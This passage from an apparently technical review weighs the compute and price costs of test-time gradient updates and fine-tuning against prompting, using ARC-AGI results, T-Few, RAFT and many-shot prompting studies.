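The model computes the loss on each chunk using the weights produced by updates on earlier chunks, whereas ordinary pretraining would use $W_0$ in every term. It then trains on that chunk before moving to the next, so the training loss is the same as the test-time loss. Computing its gradient requires differentiating through the updates, as in full MAML.

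The inner loop updates one feed-forward layer in each block of the last quarter of the network. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed during reading, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. In a 24-layer model, updating only the last one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six layers was enough, and updating 12 did no better.

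On 8,000-token texts, a model with 760 million weights had a loss of 2.805 with these updates, compared with 2.827 for one with full attention. On average, the updated model gave the correct next token about 2% more probability. In the main comparison, which used models with 3 billion weights on held-out books of up to 128,000 tokens, the meta-learned model kept a lower loss than full attention throughout the text, though most of its lead came early on. It was also 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, because its work per token does not grow with the length of the text. Tandon and colleagues found that the lead shrank as they trained small models for longer and then levelled off, so part of it may reflect an undertrained baseline.

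The updated weights store very little exact detail. In one test, the model had to read a long text and then repeat a pass-key hidden in it. The last row of the table gives the share of the text still inside the attention window.

| Length of text (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Meta-learned updates | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
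| Share of text in the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

If the key is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a model that finds the key only when it is still in the window would get these scores. The gradient steps must capture something that helps with prediction, perhaps the topic, style or recurring names, but they did not preserve the key. A prompt is the better place for information that the model must reproduce exactly.

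The experiment is strong evidence that the outer loop makes gradient steps far more useful on texts like those in training. It does not test distribution shift, because the last stage of training and the evaluation both used books. Zhang and colleagues' attempt to make a gradient step imitate a prompt lost almost all its benefit when the training task changed.

### ARC-AGI-2 on a fixed budget

The 2025 contest run by the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the original puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Each entry runs offline on four modest graphics processors and has at most 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, or 12 processor-minutes per puzzle. NVARC won with a score of 24%, using a method much like Akyürek and colleagues'. NVARC trained a model with at most 4 billion weights on millions of synthetic and altered examples, then trained an adapter on each test puzzle.

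By then, frozen commercial models had passed that score at a higher price. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle and a system that repeatedly refined answers from Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for about $30. NVARC's entry cost $0.20 per puzzle. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, had scored 82.8% on the public puzzles of the original ARC-AGI, about 20 points above Akyürek and colleagues' best combination.

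Frozen models have since won on equal hardware too. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran three open models on ARC-AGI-2 under the contest's limits. They fine-tuned two of the models beforehand, but only the first model trained on the test puzzles.

| Model | How it adapts to a puzzle | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid model, 4 billion weights | Gradient steps on the demonstrations, then direct prediction of the grid | 33.1 |
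| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion weights | Long written reasoning, then a program that it checks on the demonstrations | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion weights, 6 billion active per token | Written reasoning with a tool for checking programs | 56.7 |

Repeated runs of the first model varied by about two points, so the gaps are real. However, the models differ in size and in training, and Nguyen and Trinh did not try gradient steps on the two reasoning models. The table shows that frozen reasoning models have become the better choice under this budget, but it doesn't show whether gradient steps would have helped them. Those steps would have used some of the same 12 hours, and the 27-billion-weight model had time for only one long attempt at each test input.

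Checked programs use the demonstrations as tests instead of as context or training data. For the falling squares, the model might write a short program that moves each red square down, run it on the example inputs, and compare the results with the example outputs. Any mismatch shows that the rule is wrong, whereas a gradient step doesn't provide such a clear check. A wrong program could still pass if, for example, it let red squares fall through blue ones and the demonstrations never showed the two in the same column. Still, Nguyen and Trinh found that the programs that passed were usually right.

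Their attempts to improve the gradient-based model bear more directly on distribution shift. Further fine-tuning on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score from 29.0% to 31.7%, and better scheduling raised it to 33.1%. They also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but no model trained on these beat the one trained on real puzzles alone. The synthetic grids were about twice as large as the real ones, and the output had the same shape as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public test puzzles. In the experiments on linear functions, a wide range of training tasks was enough for transformers to generalise, but those tasks came from the same family as the test tasks, whereas the synthetic puzzles, though varied, differed from the test puzzles in these ways.

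The other extreme is to train a tiny network almost entirely at test time. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half, jointly on the training puzzles and the test puzzles' demonstrations. Each puzzle had its own learned vector to indicate which rule applied. The network solved 44% of the original public puzzles, far more than the frozen GPT-4o's 9%, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept that the original test puzzles need. The original ARC-AGI may therefore test new combinations of familiar ideas more than entirely new ones, which would make the task shift milder than it first appears.

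### The 2026 results

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how the winning system adapts to a puzzle, so its score can't be used as evidence for or against gradient steps at test time.

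*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard. It runs on the same kind of hardware as Nguyen and Trinh's systems and uses the same base model as their best one. Several copies of the model separately write and test programs for the puzzle, and another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In each contest, one of Frieder's selected entries used weights trained further by reinforcement learning. The system's 30-point lead over Nguyen and Trinh's result probably comes from how it uses the model, from engineering that fits more work into the time limit, and perhaps from this extra training. Frieder does not credit any single part.

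ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, drops the demonstrations. An agent enters a small game with no stated rules or goal and has to act to find out what its moves do. It collects its own data, like the agents in the simulated control tasks. The leading systems on this test adapt through text they write for themselves. Frieder's agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and never train on the test games. They scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard.

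*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models with frozen weights went from 0.5% on the hidden games in March to 7.8% in July. Their system has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan its moves by running the program. Without changing any weights, it scored 99% on the public games with Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of GPT-5.6's earlier failure to memory. The model did far better when the software kept its reasoning between moves and condensed old context instead of losing it.

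In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on hidden games with software that let it carry forward notes of its choice. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to Faisal, and Claude Fable 5.2 led there with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that also preserved its reasoning between moves.

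## The cost of prompting and of tuning

Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training took about seven minutes per ARC-AGI puzzle and produced an adapter that was useless for the next puzzle. Most tasks have more than one question, so the compute used for tuning can be spread over many answers, while a prompted model has to process its demonstrations again for each one. The total compute has three parts. The outer loop (pretraining and any meta-training) runs once for all tasks. Adaptation happens once per task and uses no compute if the examples go in the prompt. Answering happens once per question.

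### T-Few against prompted GPT-3

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, made the best-known case for tuning on grounds of cost. Their method, T-Few, starts from T0, a language model with 11 billion weights that had already trained on a wide mixture of language tasks written as prompts. T-Few freezes those weights and learns a few vectors that rescale the model's activations. In a feed-forward layer, for example, the computation changes as follows:

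$$W_2\,\gamma(W_1 x) \;\;\rightarrow\;\; W_2\,\big(l \odot \gamma(W_1 x)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the layer's nonlinear function, $l$ is the learned vector, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Two more vectors rescale the keys and values in each attention layer. All the vectors' entries start at 1, so the model initially behaves as before. On a version of T0 with 3 billion weights, this was the only one of ten parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA, that beat fine-tuning all the weights.

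The training loss has two extra terms for multiple-choice questions. One lowers the probability of the wrong answers, and the other scores answers by their average log-probability per token, so that short answers have no advantage. Every task gets the same 1,000 steps on batches of eight sequences, which is about 160 passes over 50 examples. Liu and colleagues fixed these settings in advance because someone with only 50 labelled examples has too few to set any aside for choosing them.

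They tested it on nine datasets that T0 had not been trained on, with 20 to 70 examples each. The arithmetic operation counts are estimates.

| Method | Weights | Accuracy (%) | Operations per answer | Operations to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | 72.4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| T0, no examples | 11 billion | 66.9 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 0 |
| T5, prompted | 11 billion | 49.6 | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 0 |
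| GPT-3, prompted | 13 billion | 60.3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | 66.6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0 |

The estimates assume that a model like GPT-3 with $N$ weights uses $2N$ operations to process a token and $6N$ to train on one. T0 sends each token through half of its network, which halves both numbers. A typical question and its answer options took 103 tokens, and a typical prompt had 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens each. GPT-3 therefore needs $2 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times (41 \times 98 + 103)$ operations per answer, about 1,300 times as many as T-Few.

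The demonstrations account for only a factor of 40 in that ratio. The other factor of 32 arises because T0 is 16 times smaller than the largest GPT-3 and processes each token with half its weights. Training T-Few on a task takes about as much compute as 20 answers from the largest GPT-3. If the prompted model is instead T5, which is the same size as T0, T-Few has to produce about 600 answers before its savings make up for the compute used in training.

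With no examples, T0 already matched the largest GPT-3, so the gradient steps account for 5.5 points of the accuracy gap and T0's earlier training for the rest. Liu and colleagues also found that T0 did worse with few-shot prompts than with no examples. Their experiment therefore lacks a prompted model that has T0's size and training and also learns well from demonstrations.

### Eleven practical tasks with 50 labels each

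Liu and colleagues then ran the same recipe on RAFT (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 11 classification tasks that someone would plausibly pay a research assistant to do. These include finding reports of drug side effects in medical case notes, spotting unfair clauses in terms of service, and deciding which papers belong in a systematic review. Each task has 50 randomly drawn labelled examples and no further labels for choosing settings.

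On RAFT, T-Few scored 75.8%, crowdsourced workers 73.5% and the prompted 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 62.7%. These are macro-averaged F1 scores, although Liu and colleagues call them accuracies. The workers were not experts, which matters for the legal and medical tasks.

GPT-3 also had less information. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, so Alex and colleagues picked the labelled examples most similar to each question and shortened them to fit. On one task, the model must sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories. With 50 examples, at least 27 categories have none, and GPT-3 scored 29.9% against the workers' 60.7%. Current models could easily read all 50 examples in full, so tuning probably wouldn't keep its 13-point lead if the test were rerun with a modern prompted model. The result shows that gradient steps on 50 examples can work well on practical tasks outside a model's training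 mixture. It doesn't show how tuning handles input shift, since the examples and the test questions come from the same collection.

### How many questions repay the tuning?

Take a task with 32 demonstrations of 100 tokens each and questions of 100 tokens. Prompting adds 3,200 tokens to every question. Suppose that tuning makes 30 passes over the same demonstrations, and that training on a token costs about three times as much as processing it. Tuning then costs

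$$30 \times 3{,}200 \times 3 = 288{,}000$$

token-passes, where one token-pass is the work of processing one token once. Dividing by 3,200 gives 90, so tuning is cheaper in total after 90 questions, provided that both methods use the same model and are equally accurate.

Tuning breaks even with prompting after $3E/c$ questions, regardless of the prompt's size, where $E$ is the number of training passes and $c$ is the compute used by a prompt token relative to an ordinary one. T-Few's recipe is an exception because it trains on 8,000 sequences regardless of the number of examples. With 32 examples of 100 tokens, it would need 750 questions to break even.

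The value of $c$ is 1 only if the model processes the demonstrations from scratch for each question. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations for the demonstrations do not depend on the question that follows, so a provider can store their attention keys and values and reuse them. Prompt caching, as this is called, saves computation but takes a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues calculated that GPT-3 would need over 144 gigabytes to store the keys and values for 32 examples of 512 tokens.

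Providers now sell cached tokens at a steep discount. The table uses December 2026 prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Google's listings for Gemini. The last column applies the formula above with 30 passes.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 900 |
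| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | 900 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 1,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 1,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 3,600 |

These discounts depend on steady traffic. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour, and each use restarts that period. If questions arrive ten minutes apart, the five-minute cache expires every time and costs more than no caching. OpenAI offers storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 12-hour version costs 2.5 times the input price. With one question an hour for 12 hours, the average cost of the demonstrations falls to about a quarter of the full price, so the break-even point is near 350 questions. Google instead adds a storage fee, which is less than a fifth of a cent an hour for 3,200 tokens.

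Caching also requires the start of the prompt to be identical each time. Picking the most similar examples for each question, as Alex and colleagues did for GPT-3, can improve accuracy but loses most of the caching discount.

### Costs outside the calculation

A tuned model has extra weights to store and serve. T-Few's vectors take up 4.2 megabytes per task, compared with 16 kilobytes for the text of the demonstrations, but the vectors for 10,000 tasks would need only as much disk space as T0 itself. Serving is harder than storage because a server is efficient when it processes many customers' questions in one batch, which is awkward if each question needs a different version of the weights. T-Few's vectors multiply activations, so each question in a batch can have its own vectors. Liu and colleagues consider methods that change the weight matrices, such as LoRA, computationally demanding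 or cumbersome for batches that mix tasks.

The calculation also counts only input. For a one-word label on a film review, input is nearly the whole cost. But if Claude Fable 5.2 writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the output costs 8 cents at $40 per million tokens. The 3,200 demonstration tokens cost 2.6 cents at full price and less than a tenth of a cent from the cache, so removing cached demonstrations saves very little.

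The price of training is not always three times that of input. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens, about eight times the $3 per million input tokens it charges to run the tuned model. If the untuned model cost the same to run, it would take 250 questions to recover the cost of 30 training passes, or 1,000 with cached prompts.

This comparison no longer matters in practice for most customers, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and will not let existing ones start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned copies of GPT-4.1 will shut down with the base model on 14 January. Users can move a prompt to the replacement model the same day, though it may need rewriting, but they lose the gains from tuning when the tuned model shuts down. Tuning remains available for models with downloadable weights and through services such as Tinker, for which Thinking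 Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate charges for training, input, cached input and output.

Falling prices make a large investment in one model even riskier. Sending 3,300 tokens to Claude Haiku 5.5 without caching costs about 0.03 cents, roughly the same as sending 100 tokens to a tuned GPT-4.1. This comparison doesn't measure answer quality, but it means that a cheaper model can eliminate the savings from tuning before a few thousand questions have arrived.

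### What meta-training adds

MAML's outer loop requires compute beyond pretraining. If one training task has 32 examples for the inner loop and 32 for the outer loss, each 100 tokens long, then five inner steps and one outer gradient take six training passes over 3,200 tokens each, or 57,600 token-passes. Ordinary training on the same 64 examples takes 19,200. The outer loop therefore takes three times as much compute as ordinary training, even for first-order MAML.

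Full MAML also needs time to compute second derivatives and memory to store activations. Recomputing the activations when needed saves memory but takes more time. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, MAML took more than twice as long to train as MetaICL.

Faster adaptation could make up for the extra computation of meta-training. If a meta-learned start needs five passes over a new task's examples where an ordinary one needs 30, it saves 240,000 token-passes per task. Suppose the outer loop processes 100,000 training tasks and uses 38,400 more token-passes on each than ordinary training would. It then takes 16,000 new tasks to recover the difference, and more if second derivatives are counted. A company with five classification jobs will never reach that number, but one that treats each user or document as a task might. This helps explain why recent meta-learned systems for language models mostly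 adapt to users and documents.

T-Few has a counterpart to this outer loop that needs less computation. Before tuning on any new task, Liu and colleagues trained the rescaling vectors on T0's original mixture of tasks by ordinary gradient descent, with no inner loop. This took 1.6 million sequences, as many as tuning on 200 tasks, and raised accuracy on the 3-billion-weight model from 64.6% to 65.8%. Their operation counts exclude this step and the pretraining of every model in the comparison.

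### From a few examples to many

Long context windows allow hundreds of examples in a prompt (many-shot prompting). Under T-Few's fixed recipe, tuning takes the same amount of compute regardless of the number of examples, but each extra example in a prompt adds to the compute needed for every answer. The table shows the number of questions at which tuning and prompting use the same total compute, still assuming 100 tokens per example.

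| Examples | Prompt at full price | Cached at a tenth | Cached at a fortieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,800 | 48,000 | 192,000 |
| 32 | 750 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

With only a few examples, prompting is hard to beat on cost, but with hundreds, the case for tuning depends on caching. The examples also have to improve the answers enough to justify the tokens they use. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tested this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model got question-and-answer examples either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The test was MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10.

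Adding random high-quality examples improved the first answer up to about 30 examples and then stopped helping, although Mistral's context window could hold about 50 and Llama's more than 200. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on translation, summarisation and classification, where many-shot prompting clearly improved results. They suspect that a model can pick up the style of a good answer from a few examples and learns little more from the rest.

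On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost identical first-answer scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning scored higher with more. On Llama, prompting scored higher between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. The often-repeated conclusion that the two are equal up to 50 examples therefore holds for one model and one kind of question.

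Choosing examples carefully can be more efficient than adding more. Zhao and colleagues started from a published prompt with three examples, tried 100 candidates for a fourth, and kept the best. This raised Llama's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, matching the best score from random examples. The search requires a full benchmark run for each candidate, graded by a strong model. Zhao and colleagues also chose the example using the same benchmark that measured the improvement. On a second benchmark, the same example helped Llama but made Mistral slightly worse.

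The study's follow-up questions test distribution shift, because none of the examples contained a second turn. Fine-tuned models did better on these questions as the number of examples grew, while prompted models did worse, and eventually worse than with no examples, apparently because they copied the single-turn style. Fine-tuning on a narrow set generalised better here, the opposite of what Brown and colleagues' argument about spurious correlations would suggest. Zhao and colleagues raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44 by extending the three original examples to two turns each, though the version that Llama's developers had tuned for conversation scored 7.73.
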